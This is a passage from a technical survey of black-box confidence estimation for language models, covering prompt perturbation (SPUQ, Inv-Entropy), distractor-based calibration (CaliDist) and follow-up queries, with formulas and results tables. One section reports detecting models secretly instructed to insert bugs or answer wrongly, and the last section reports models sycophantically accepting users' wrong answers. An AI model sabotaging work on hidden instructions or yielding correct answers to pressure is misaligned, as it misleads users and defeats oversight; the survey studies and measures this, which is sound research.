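The simplest way to turn perturbed answers into a confidence score is to measure how well they agree with the original answer, which requires no training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *SPUQ* ("sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification") for models whose only available output is text. Pedapati and colleagues went further by training a classifier to weight each kind of disagreement.

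### SPUQ: a score from weighted agreement

The method starts from a prompt $x_0$ and a temperature $T_0$, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. It has four steps:

1. Create $k$ perturbed inputs $(x_i, T_i)$ by changing the prompt, the temperature or both.
2. Send the original and perturbed inputs to the model, and collect the answers $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_k$.
3. Measure the textual similarity $s(y_0, y_i)$ between the original answer and each other answer, and the similarity $w_i = s(x_0, x_i)$ between the prompts.
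4. Average the answer similarities, with the prompt similarities as weights:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

The weights limit how much a bad paraphrase affects $c$. If all the weights are equal, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, $c$ equals the stability defined earlier.

Gao and colleagues changed prompts by having ChatGPT write all $k$ paraphrases in one call, by adding meaningless characters such as line breaks, or by replacing the system message (a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant") with a similar one. Paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of their tests.

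In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It answered "No" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is older. Its answers to four paraphrases were Yes, No, Yes and No, so the score was 0.50. GPT-3 gave each of those answers a probability of at least 83%, so it was confident under every wording even though its answers changed. Gao and colleagues also tested a second rule, which averages the model's confidence in its answers. For these five probabilities, that rule gives 0.92, which does not reflect the disagreement.

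SPUQ trains no classifier, but Gao and colleagues used 30 labelled questions to choose the perturbation, temperature and similarity measure that gave the lowest ECE. When they repeated this for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA with five sets of 30 questions, they got three different combinations, with ECEs on the test questions between 0.082 and 0.103. All of them used a raised temperature. A higher temperature makes the answers to every question more varied and so lowers every score, which can reduce the ECE of an overconfident method without improving its ranking. Part of the reported halving of ECE may therefore come from the temperature. The benefit of adding more perturbed inputs levelled off at about five.

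### Six ways to make answers vary

Pedapati and colleagues collect answers in six ways and keep the results separate:

- Repeated sampling leaves the prompt alone and produces five answers. One comes from always taking the most probable token, one from beam search, which follows several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable, and three from random sampling.
- Back-translation puts the text into French and back into English.
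- Sentence reordering moves up to five sentences that contain named entities, such as people and places.
- Sentence repetition picks one sentence with a named entity and repeats it three times.
- Stopword removal deletes very common words such as "the" and "are", but keeps negations.
- Response splitting cuts a response of two or more sentences into two parts. An entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, then estimates the probability that the parts contradict each other.

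Only four of the six methods are perturbations, because repeated sampling and response splitting do not change the prompt. Those four edit the prompt's background passage, or the question if there is no passage. Pedapati and colleagues chose back-translation because a language model left parts out when they asked it to paraphrase long passages. Response splitting hardly applies to their question-answering experiments, where most prompts ask for an answer of fewer than five words.

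Each of the first five strategies yields the two features described earlier, the number of groups with distinct meanings and the average word overlap. Two answers belong to the same group if the entailment model classifies each as implying the other. ROUGE measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Response splitting adds one more feature, the highest contradiction probability over several ways of splitting the response, for a total of eleven. The correctness labels also use ROUGE, with a threshold of 0.3.

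### The Normandy question, worked through

Pedapati and colleagues illustrate the strategies with a passage from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The passage describes Normandy as a region of France and traces the Normans to raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway. The question is which country Normandy is in. They show four answers from repeated sampling and one for each altered prompt. In the table, their answers come first in each row, followed by invented ones to make five.

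| Strategy | Answers | Groups | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | France, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, France | 4 | 0.1 |
| Back-translation | Iceland, France, France, France, France | 2 | 0.6 |
| Sentence reordering | Denmark, Denmark, France, France, France | 2 | 0.4 |
| Sentence repetition | France, France, France, France, Denmark | 2 | 0.6 |
| Stopword removal | Norway, Norway, Norway, Norway, Norway | 1 | 1.0 |

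Five answers make ten pairs. In the reordering row, four of those pairs match (one pair of Denmarks and three pairs of Frances), so the average overlap is 0.4.

For three of the four models tested on SQuAD, the trained classifier gave noticeable weight to only two features: the overlap after reordering, $x_1$, and the number of groups after repetition, $x_2$. Suppose that training produced the invented values $b = -0.2$, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -0.8$. The probability that the original answer is correct is then

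$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-0.2 + 3 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.6}} \approx 0.35$$

If all the answers had agreed, the result would have been 0.88.

If the original answer was France, 0.35 is too low. But the classifier would also output 0.35 if the original answer was Denmark, because these features compare the answers within a row with one another, not with the original answer. They measure how much the model's answers to the question vary, so they cannot show which answer deserves more trust. SPUQ's rule can, because it compares the original answer with the answers to altered prompts. With equal weights, France matches 11 of those 20 answers and scores 0.55, while Denmark matches 3 and scores 0.15.

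The last row of the table shows another form of the same problem. Every answer in it differs from the original answer, France, yet both features indicate perfect agreement. A feature measuring agreement with the original answer would fix this without further calls to the model.

### Model calls and labelled examples

Pedapati and colleagues' method needs 25 model calls per question, five for each of five strategies. Response splitting adds no calls because it reuses an existing answer. Training on 1,000 questions therefore takes 25,000 calls. The method also uses a much smaller entailment model to compare up to ten pairs of answers per strategy in both directions, or up to 100 comparisons per question. SPUQ with five paraphrases needs seven calls per question, including one to write the paraphrases.

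They tested how far they could reduce this. The table gives AUROC for some of their combinations of model and dataset. TriviaQA contains trivia questions and Natural Questions contains Google searches, both without a passage. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage.

| Model and dataset | 250 training questions | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000, three answers per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
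| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, SQuAD | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, CoQA | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Flan-UL2, Natural Questions | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Going from 250 to 1,000 training questions raised AUROC by about three points on average over the 16 question-answering combinations. The largest gain was seven points, for Flan-UL2 on Natural Questions. Six of those points came from going from 500 to 1,000 questions, which is odd because gains usually shrink as data is added. ECE improved by one to three points in every combination. So few examples are enough because the classifier has only eleven features. When Pedapati and colleagues added the prompt's tokens as up to 256 more features, the scores barely improved and sometimes fell, possibly because the classifier overfit the training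 questions.

Sampling three answers per strategy instead of five cut the calls per question from 25 to 15 and lowered AUROC by at most three points. That loss is small given how much coarser the features become. If any two answers either match fully or not at all, the average overlap among three answers can only be 0, 1/3 or 1, whereas among five it can take seven values.

### What rewording adds to repeated sampling

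Pedapati and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their weights for 20 combinations of model and dataset, including two summarization models. Overlap among repeated samples ranked first in ten combinations, including all the models on TriviaQA and CoQA. Overlap after sentence reordering ranked first for all four models on SQuAD. On Natural Questions, back-translation ranked first for three models and stopword removal for the fourth. Stopword removal also ranked first for BART, a summarization model, on both of its datasets. The rankings were similar enough across models that Pedapati and colleagues tried using one model's classifier on another.

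So in half of the cases, the feature with the most weight needs no perturbation. This is a reason to doubt the value of rewording, but the weights don't measure that value. The size of a weight depends on the scale of its feature. Group counts run from 1 to 5 and overlaps from 0 to 1, so raw weights will tend to be larger for overlaps, which ranked first in 19 of the 20 combinations. Features can also duplicate one another, since the answers to altered prompts contain sampling noise too, and training may put nearly all the weight on one of two features that carry the same information.

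Such duplication seems to occur on Natural Questions. Overlap after sentence reordering was among the top four features there for every model, although a Google search is usually a single sentence with nothing to reorder. The feature was probably measuring the overlap between answers sampled repeatedly from the same prompt.

A better test gives both approaches the same number of model calls. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, divided a fixed number of answers between different wordings and repeated samples of each wording. They converted the answers $Y$ into embeddings and used their total variance as the uncertainty score. With $\theta$ standing for the wording, it splits into two parts:

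$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta])$$

The first part is the average spread among answers to one wording, and the second is the spread between wordings. Sampling a single prompt repeatedly can detect only the first. Cox and colleagues then measured how well the total ranked right answers above wrong ones.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, one wording, 12 answers | AUROC, six wordings, two answers each |
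|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For the two chat models, rewording added three to five points without requiring more answers. On TriviaQA, six GPT-3.5 answers, each to a different wording, did better (0.849) than twelve answers to the same wording. For the base model, which had no chat training, rewording added almost nothing. Cox and colleagues suggest that chat training makes a model depend more on the exact wording. Chat training is also known to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which makes repeated samples look more certain than they should.

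These models are several generations old, and the advantage may not carry over to newer ones that reason before answering. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that on such models, existing prompt-based methods rarely showed a statistically significant difference from repeated sampling in either accuracy or calibration.

Perturbations do not always have a detectable effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested whether altering descriptions of medical cases changed a model's answers more than repeating the same prompt did. It found a larger change in 14 of 24 combinations of perturbation, task and model. In the other ten, a classifier's features might contain little except sampling noise.

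*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) collects seven answers to reworded versions of each question and seven to the original, a design suited to separating the two effects. It measures agreement as the share of matching pairs among the seven answers to the reworded versions, and a missing answer matches nothing. For example, two As, three Bs and two missing answers give 4 matching pairs out of 21. A model that sometimes replies in a format the program cannot read therefore looks unstable on this measure, even if its readable answers all agree.

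### Whether the altered prompt means the same

Pedapati and colleagues checked their perturbations on SQuAD by using an entailment model to test whether the original prompt implied the altered one. It did in 99.1% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the perturbation. But they did not test whether the altered prompt implied the original, so a passage could lose the sentence that contains the answer and still pass. In their own example, the back-translated passage about Normandy no longer mentions that the Normans merged with the Carolingian cultures of West France.

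SQuAD is also the easy case for stopword removal, because only the passage changes. When there is no passage, stopword removal changes the question itself. Pedapati and colleagues used the stopword list from the software toolkit NLTK, which includes "who", "was", "before" and "after". Removing the listed words turns an example question from Cox and colleagues, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", into "British Prime Minister Arthur Balfour?". If a model replies "Balfour" to this, that doesn't show that its answer to the original question is unstable.

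*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses a different check of whether perturbations are neutral. On a set of school statistics questions, it compares the number of correct answers in 30 responses to each original prompt with the number in 30 responses to a perturbed one. Across 26 models, the differences centred on zero, which rules out perturbations that systematically give away the answer or mislead the model. As with the steady averages described earlier, accuracy on individual questions could still rise or fall a lot, and the paper acknowledges that the result does not prove every perturbation neutral.

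### Errors in the labels

The ROUGE threshold introduces its own errors. The common version of ROUGE balances the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "France", the reply "It is a region of France" scores 0.29 and is labeled "wrong". Limiting answer length prevents most errors of this kind, but it doesn't prevent near misses from being labeled "right". For example, "November 9, 2017" scores 0.67 against a reference of "November 9, 2018" and gets that label.

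Such near misses distort the training in two ways. A model that guesses a date will often give different years under different wordings, so some unstable answers are labelled correct and the classifier learns to give instability less weight. The overlap features also use ROUGE, so two answers with different years register as only mild disagreement, even though they are different answers.

The summarization results give some idea of the size of the problem. When Pedapati and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of ROUGE to judge the summaries, the classifier's AUROC rose by four to seven points for all four combinations of model and dataset. They did not run this comparison for question answering.

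### Inv-Entropy: measuring disagreement with a random walk

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, tried to give perturbation a firmer mathematical basis. They begin with a simplified case in which a question is a point $x$ in space, the true answer is a number $f^*(x)$ and the model's answer is a number $\hat f(x)$. They move the question by small random steps of size $\sigma$ in directions that leave the true answer unchanged, the equivalent of paraphrasing it. The variance of the model's answers is then approximately

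$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x')] \approx \sigma^2\,\|\nabla \hat f(x)\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where $\nabla \hat f$ is the direction in which the model's answer increases fastest and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the corresponding direction for the true answer. The model's answers vary if it responds to features of the question that do not matter. But a model whose answers are always exactly 5 too high has $\theta = 0$, so its answers do not vary at all. The formula justifies perturbing a question to find misplaced sensitivity, and also shows why stable mistakes escape.

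Real questions and answers are texts, so the method works with similarities. There are $N$ prompts, the original and its rewordings, and each has one answer.

1. Compute the similarity between every pair of prompts and divide each row by its sum. This gives a matrix $P_x$, whose entries are the chances of stepping from one prompt to another in a random walk that favours similar texts. Do the same for the answers to get $P_y$.
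2. Multiply the matrices to get $Q = P_yP_x$. The entry $Q_{ji}$ is the chance of starting at answer $j$, stepping to a similar answer, and then stepping from that answer's prompt to prompt $i$. Song and colleagues interpret it as the probability that prompt $i$ lies behind answer $j$, which is the "inverse" in the name.
3. Compute the uncertainty from the entries that pair each prompt with its own answer:

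$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{ii}\ln Q_{ii}$$

4. To allow for sampling noise, collect several answers to each prompt, repeatedly draw one answer per prompt, and average the resulting values of $H$.

In an invented case with ten prompts, if all the answers are identical, every $Q_{ii}$ is 0.1 and $H$ is 2.30. If the answers have nothing in common, $H$ rises to only 2.43 when the similarity between any two prompts is 0.9, and to 3.10 when it is 0.5. If the prompts are perfect paraphrases with a similarity of 1, $H$ is 2.30 whatever the answers are, so the measure can detect disagreement only if the prompts differ somewhat from one another.

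This may help explain why a more aggressive method of rewording worked better. Song and colleagues built a genetic algorithm that replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes some, splices altered sentences together, and repeats this over several generations. It gave higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on the three datasets where they compared the two. But it often changes the question. It produced ten versions of a question about which golfer won both the British and US Opens in 1982, and six of them ask about a "driver" or a "medalist". Such changes may help to predict correctness, if only a model that has learned the fact recovers the answer from the remaining clues. They are unsuitable for measuring stability, which requires asking the same question each time.

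With ChatGPT's paraphrases and GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.695 on GSM8K to 0.788 on TriviaQA. These were the highest scores in the comparison, but several of its leads were smaller than the margins of error, which ranged from ±0.04 to ±0.06. Repeated sampling again accounted for part of the performance. With only one answer per prompt, AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.604 on MMLU and by 0.02 to 0.05 on the other four datasets. The full method uses ten prompts with several answers each, so it needs at least as much computation as SPUQ.

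Inv-Entropy requires no training, but $H$ is not a probability, so Song and colleagues had to use labelled answers to fit a curve that maps $H$ to a number between 0 and 1 before they could compute Brier scores. They also propose a test that needs no labels, which measures the share of questions for which uncertainty rises each time the temperature does. A measure can do well on this test by tracking the randomness of sampling, even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

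### Classifiers that use more than disagreement

Two methods from 2026 give the classifier evidence that can't be obtained from answers to reworded prompts. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) combine existing uncertainty scores with the model's record on similar questions. For each new question, they find the 20 most similar questions in a labelled collection. How similar each one is and whether the model answered it correctly become features for the classifier. They then train a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and keep whichever ranks better.

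Training on past errors could help a classifier catch some mistakes that a model repeats however the prompt is worded. For example, a model that always gives Istanbul as the capital of Turkey may also have failed on other countries whose largest city is not the capital. The classifier can learn from those failures only if the labelled collection contains such questions.

The uncertainty scores in these experiments come from 21 answers to the unchanged prompt, though Mbacke and colleagues note that answers to paraphrases would fit the same framework. The 20 extra answers per question helped much more on SimpleQA than on SciQ, a set of science questions. When the researchers removed the features based on repeated sampling and kept only the past record and the model's stated confidence, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.667 on SimpleQA and from 0.911 to 0.894 on SciQ.

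Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, present a method that answers a multiple-choice question with a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. A smaller set means less uncertainty. A small neural network uses the language model's hidden state to assign a probability to each option. The method averages these probabilities over six wordings of the question and keeps every option whose average is above a threshold set using labelled questions. Averaging removes the disagreement between wordings, which SPUQ and Pedapati and colleagues use as evidence of uncertainty.

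Xin and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using Qwen3-8B on five datasets. They set the threshold on original questions and tested on reworded ones. With the language model's own probabilities, the sets contained 2.89 options on average. The small network reduced this to 1.37 without paraphrases. Training it on paraphrases and averaging over six wordings lowered it only to 1.33, so the network accounts for about 97% of the reduction.

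Part of the network's advantage is that it was trained on correct answers and so answers the questions itself. It chose the right option for 79.8% of the reworded questions, compared with 65.7% for the language model's own probabilities. Averaging over the paraphrases also made the output steadier, with 16% fewer options entering or leaving the set after a rewording. When Xin and colleagues averaged the language model's own probabilities instead, the sets changed more after a rewording, and the share that contained the right answer fell from 91.4% to 86.1%, below the 90% target.

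## Challenging the answer with misleading statements and follow-up questions

Unlike a reworded question, the misleading statements in CaliDist give the model a reason to change its answer. The method lowers the confidence score if the model changes its answer or becomes less sure of it. Jawad and Caragea built CaliDist mainly for classification tasks, where the model picks one label from a fixed list. In MNLI, for example, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

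### How CaliDist works

The program first asks the original question and records the answer $a_0$ and its confidence $p_0$, which is either a token probability or a percentage that the model states. If the task has $c$ labels, the program then writes $m$ distractors in favour of each of the $c-1$ labels that the model did not choose, so there are $k = (c-1)m$ distractors in all. It asks the question again with each distractor and records the new answer $a_j$ and its confidence $p_j$. Jawad and Caragea tested three styles of distractor:

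- An assertion is a hint such as "An expert says the answer is", followed by a label. The program picks the opening words at random from a list of twelve, which runs from "I vaguely remember" to "Wikipedia claims" and "With my 100% confidence".
- A probing question asks "Do you think the answer could be", followed by a label.
- A corrupted sample changes the material that the model has to judge. In MNLI, the program might add "This sentence contradicts the premise" to the second sentence.

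The prompt weakens the effect of the hints. It includes instructions to treat the hint only as a reference and to rely on the model's own reasoning. Its worked examples also contain misleading hints, each followed by the right answer, so the model sees several demonstrations of ignoring a hint before the test question. Corrupted samples have a different weakness. They alter the text itself, so a model that responds to the change may be reading carefully, as with the note about Alex's weight.

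From the responses, the program computes prediction instability $\mu$, the confidence-weighted share of flips described earlier, and confidence instability $\delta$, the distance between the original confidence and the average confidence under distraction:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_j \neq a_0]\,p_j \qquad\qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p_0 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\Bigr|$$

A reliability score combines them, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ to prevent division by zero. The program rescales this score to run from 0 to 10:

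$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \lambda = 10 \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{raw}}-\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}$$

The bounds $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest raw scores in a separate set of 200 labelled examples, and the program clips later values that fall outside them. Finally, an S-shaped function of $\lambda$ multiplies the original confidence:

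$$\hat{p} = p_0 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the reliability score at which the multiplier is one half, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the multiplier rises. Jawad and Caragea try 100 values of each, from −5 to 5 for $\alpha$ and from 0.1 to 5 for $\beta$, and keep the pair with the lowest Brier score on the 200 labelled examples. They repeat this for every combination of model, dataset and distractor style. Using fewer than 200 examples gave a higher ECE, and using more helped little.

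Jawad and Caragea's method is a trained predictor that fits two parameters to labelled answers, although they describe it as needing no training. Pedapati and colleagues' logistic regression has twelve fitted parameters. Jawad and Caragea show that their S-shaped function has the same form as Platt scaling, a standard way to convert a score into a probability. However, Platt scaling uses the function's output as the probability of being correct, while their method multiplies that output by $p_0$.

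### A worked example, and where the formula fails

Suppose a model answers an MNLI question with "contradiction" at a confidence of 0.90. Given a hint favouring entailment, it keeps its answer, but its confidence falls to 0.80. Given a hint favouring neutral, it switches to "neutral" with a confidence of 0.60. Then $\mu$ is 0.60/2 = 0.30. The average confidence under distraction is 0.70, so $\delta$ is 0.20 and the raw score is 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. If the bounds are 0.5 and 20.5, $\lambda$ is 1.5. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the multiplier is 0.73 and the final confidence is 0.66.

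The table shows this case in its second row, along with four other ways the same model might respond. All the numbers are invented.

| Response to the two distractors | $\mu$ | $\delta$ | $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ | $\lambda$ | Multiplier | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer at 0.85 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Keeps it at 0.80, switches at 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
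| Keeps it at 0.45 and 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Switches twice, at 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Switches twice, at 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 10⁹ | 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The third row is a case Jawad and Caragea wanted to catch, in which the model keeps its answer but loses much of its confidence. The score fails in the last row, where the model abandons its answer both times but its confidence stays at 0.90. Because $\delta$ compares confidence in whatever answer the model gives, switching to a different answer with equal confidence counts as no change. Jawad and Caragea describe $1-\mu$ as a gate that brings the reliability score down to zero regardless of $\delta$, but dividing by a number close to zero outweighs the gate unless $\mu$ is almost exactly 1. A larger $\varepsilon$ does not help much. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the raw score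 in the last row is still 10, which is higher than the 9.1 in the first row, where the answer survived both distractors.

A value of $\delta$ near zero can also distort the scores of other answers. If one of the 200 examples has a $\delta$ of exactly zero and no flips, $\lambda_{\max}$ becomes 10¹⁰, and every answer with an ordinary raw score gets a $\lambda$ of about 0 and therefore the same multiplier. Exact zeros should be rare with token probabilities, but they are likely when a model states its confidence in round numbers such as 90%. The formula does work well in the extreme case where the model's confidence is always exactly 1. There, $\lambda$ is ten times the share of distractors that leave the answer unchanged, as long as the 200 examples include both extremes.

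Because the multiplier is always below 1, CaliDist can lower confidence but never raise it. This suits most chat models, which tend to be overconfident, but doesn't help an underconfident one. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the ECE of Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence stayed at 22.6 points after calibration with all three distractor styles. The model seems to have been wrong on only about 10% of these questions, so most of the ECE must have come from underconfidence.

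Another limit is that $\beta$ is always positive, so a higher reliability score always means a higher multiplier. On a benchmark like SimpleQA, where most models changed their right answers more often than their wrong ones under paraphrase, the best available fit might be a nearly flat curve.

### Accuracy under distraction and the cost in model calls

Jawad and Caragea checked that instability is related to error by plotting accuracy against $\mu$ for three open models and one proprietary model, using corrupted samples. Accuracy was often above 80% or 90% where $\mu$ was 0.2 or lower, and it fell sharply as $\mu$ rose.

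Part of this relationship comes from the design. Every distractor supports a wrong label when the first answer is right, but one supports the right label when the first answer is wrong. A model with some ability to answer the question may be especially likely to switch to that label. Challenging the answer could therefore expose some mistakes that a model repeats under every paraphrase.

The scale of $\mu$ also depends on the number of labels. A model that gives two labels similar probability might switch its answer in response to only one distractor. With one distractor for each rejected label, $\mu$ would then be at most 0.5 for three labels and 0.11 for ten. This is one reason to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each task.

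With $c$ labels and $m$ distractors per rejected label, CaliDist needs $1 + (c-1)m$ calls per question, including the original one. One distractor per rejected label therefore means three calls for MNLI and ten for Yahoo Answers, which has ten labels. Jawad and Caragea present this as needing fewer calls than repeated sampling, for which they used 15. But for the assertion style they used two distractors per rejected label, which takes 19 calls on Yahoo Answers. Adding distractors did not reliably help, since ECE sometimes fell at first and then rose. For GSM8K, which has no list of labels, they used hints containing wrong numbers in the same range as the model's first answer.

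In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) ask a model for its confidence in its own answer and, separately, in several alternatives it has generated. A model with no information about a person might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and also 60% to 1990. The two cannot both be true, so they divide each confidence by the total, 1.2, which gives 50%. If the total is below 1, they leave the confidences unchanged.

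In a test of the idea behind this on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten candidate answers per question, Qwen3-8B's total confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong, although for many wrong answers it was close to zero. The correction needs no labelled examples. Like CaliDist, it can only lower confidence, but it asks the model to assess rival answers, whereas CaliDist tries to push the model towards them.

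### Asking the model about its own answer

A model can also assess its answer without any rivals. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let the model answer a question $x$, append yes-or-no questions about the answer $a$, and train a classifier on the responses. The feature for follow-up question $q_j$ is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

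$$z_j = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)}{P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j) + P(\text{no} \mid x, a, q_j)}$$

They use about 50 such questions. They wrote nine themselves, including "Are you sure?" and "Would you change your answer?", and had a GPT-4 model write another 40. Many of the 40 have nothing to do with the answer, such as "Can you create images?" and "Are you capable of generating poetry?". A logistic regression predicts whether the answer is correct from the responses to these questions, the model's confidence before and after seeing its answer and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option. They trained it on up to 5,000 labelled examples per dataset, or 1,000 for the largest Llama model and the GPT models.

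Sam and colleagues weighted these examples so that right and wrong answers counted equally. This has little effect on the ranking, but it shifts the output probabilities towards what they would be if half the answers were right. They report that ECE was still generally lower than for the model's own answer probabilities.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B. "One question" uses only the probability that the model answers "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?". "Semantic entropy" measures how widely ten sampled answers differ in meaning. "Hidden state" is a linear classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token.

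| Dataset | Follow-up questions | One question | Semantic entropy | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.948 | 0.850 | 0.633 | 0.652 |
| SQuAD | 0.949 | 0.793 | 0.521 | 0.699 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.840 | 0.676 | 0.689 | 0.786 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.847 | 0.891 |
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.605 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.593 |
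| DHate (detecting hate speech) | 0.858 | 0.661 | 0.588 | 0.978 |

Across these seven datasets and three sizes of Llama 3, the follow-up questions outperformed the hidden-state classifier in 12 of 21 combinations. This shows that follow-up questions are useful, but not that black-box access is better than white-box access, because the comparison is uneven. The model does extra computation when it processes each follow-up question, and the hidden-state classifier does not use the results. The hidden state also contains thousands of numbers, which makes it easier for a classifier to overfit a few thousand examples.

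The very high scores on SQuAD also depend on how Sam and colleagues graded the answers. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference, so a right answer with extra words was labelled wrong. A classifier that detects long-winded answers could score well on these labels.

For the GPT models, the advantage on Natural Questions disappeared. The follow-up questions scored 0.676 for GPT-3.5 and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the best sampling method in each case (0.706 and 0.696). For GPT-4o-mini, the single question about correctness did as well as all 50. The method did better on reasoning tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.732 on GSM8K and 0.792 on programming problems, where none of the other methods exceeded 0.561.

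A few questions provide most of the benefit. With Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.90 in 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.949 in 0.89 seconds for the full set. Sam and colleagues also replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest. The probability of "yes" after these sentences still helped predict correctness, though generally less well than after the real questions. Any added text yields a number that depends on the model's internal state, and the classifier learns which of these numbers go with errors, so it doesn't rely only on the model's evaluation of its answer. Sam and colleagues therefore treat the features as abstract inputs, not as explanations.

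### When the API hides probabilities

Without access to token probabilities, one can ask each follow-up question $k$ times and use the share of "yes" replies instead. With $n$ training examples, Sam and colleagues show that the error in the classifier's weights shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n}/k$. For the error to approach zero, $k$ must therefore grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, but it need not grow as fast as $n$.

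In a simulation on HaluEval, replacing GPT-3.5's known probabilities with samples drawn from them lowered AUROC by less than two points. This is a weak test because the method scored only 0.589 with the real probabilities, so the score had little room to fall. Sampling could reduce performance more where the useful differences in probability are small. If the probability of "yes" is 0.97 for one answer and 0.99 for another, ten samples will usually all be "yes" for both. Asking fifty questions with ten samples each also requires 500 short calls per answer.

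### Other uses and transfer

The same features can reveal changes in the model itself. Sam and colleagues gave GPT models a hidden instruction to insert bugs into code, and a linear classifier distinguished them from unaltered models with 99% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. On BoolQ, where the instructions were to answer wrongly or be harmful, accuracy was 87% and 93%. The features also distinguished Llama models of different sizes almost perfectly.

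That last result suggests that predictors may be hard to reuse, since the features must differ substantially from one model to the next. Sam and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Llama 3 8B scored 0.830 on SQuAD when used on the 70B model, compared with 0.894 for one trained on the 70B model itself. Moving the 70B classifier from Natural Questions to SQuAD reduced the score to 0.793, barely above the 0.782 from the single question about correctness. The loss was smaller in the opposite direction, from 0.953 to 0.896.

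### Does giving way show ignorance or deference?

CaliDist measures resistance to pressure, while the follow-up method measures something closer to self-assessment. The follow-up method never requests a second answer, so it cannot show whether the model would change its first. A model that readily abandons correct answers when given misleading statements could still rate those answers accurately under the follow-up method, but CaliDist would give it low confidence scores. CaliDist's scores are useful only if models change their answers more readily on questions they cannot answer correctly than on those they can.

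In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user push a wrong answer for three turns of a conversation with each of eight models, with reasoning turned off. The models accepted the wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles in which refuting it meant combining at least four clues. On these puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. This ratio of about ten is much larger than the ratio of 1.4 for a dissenting paraphrase from GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. The type of pressure made little difference, and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition. When two of the models reasoned at maximum effort, they never gave in on these puzzles.

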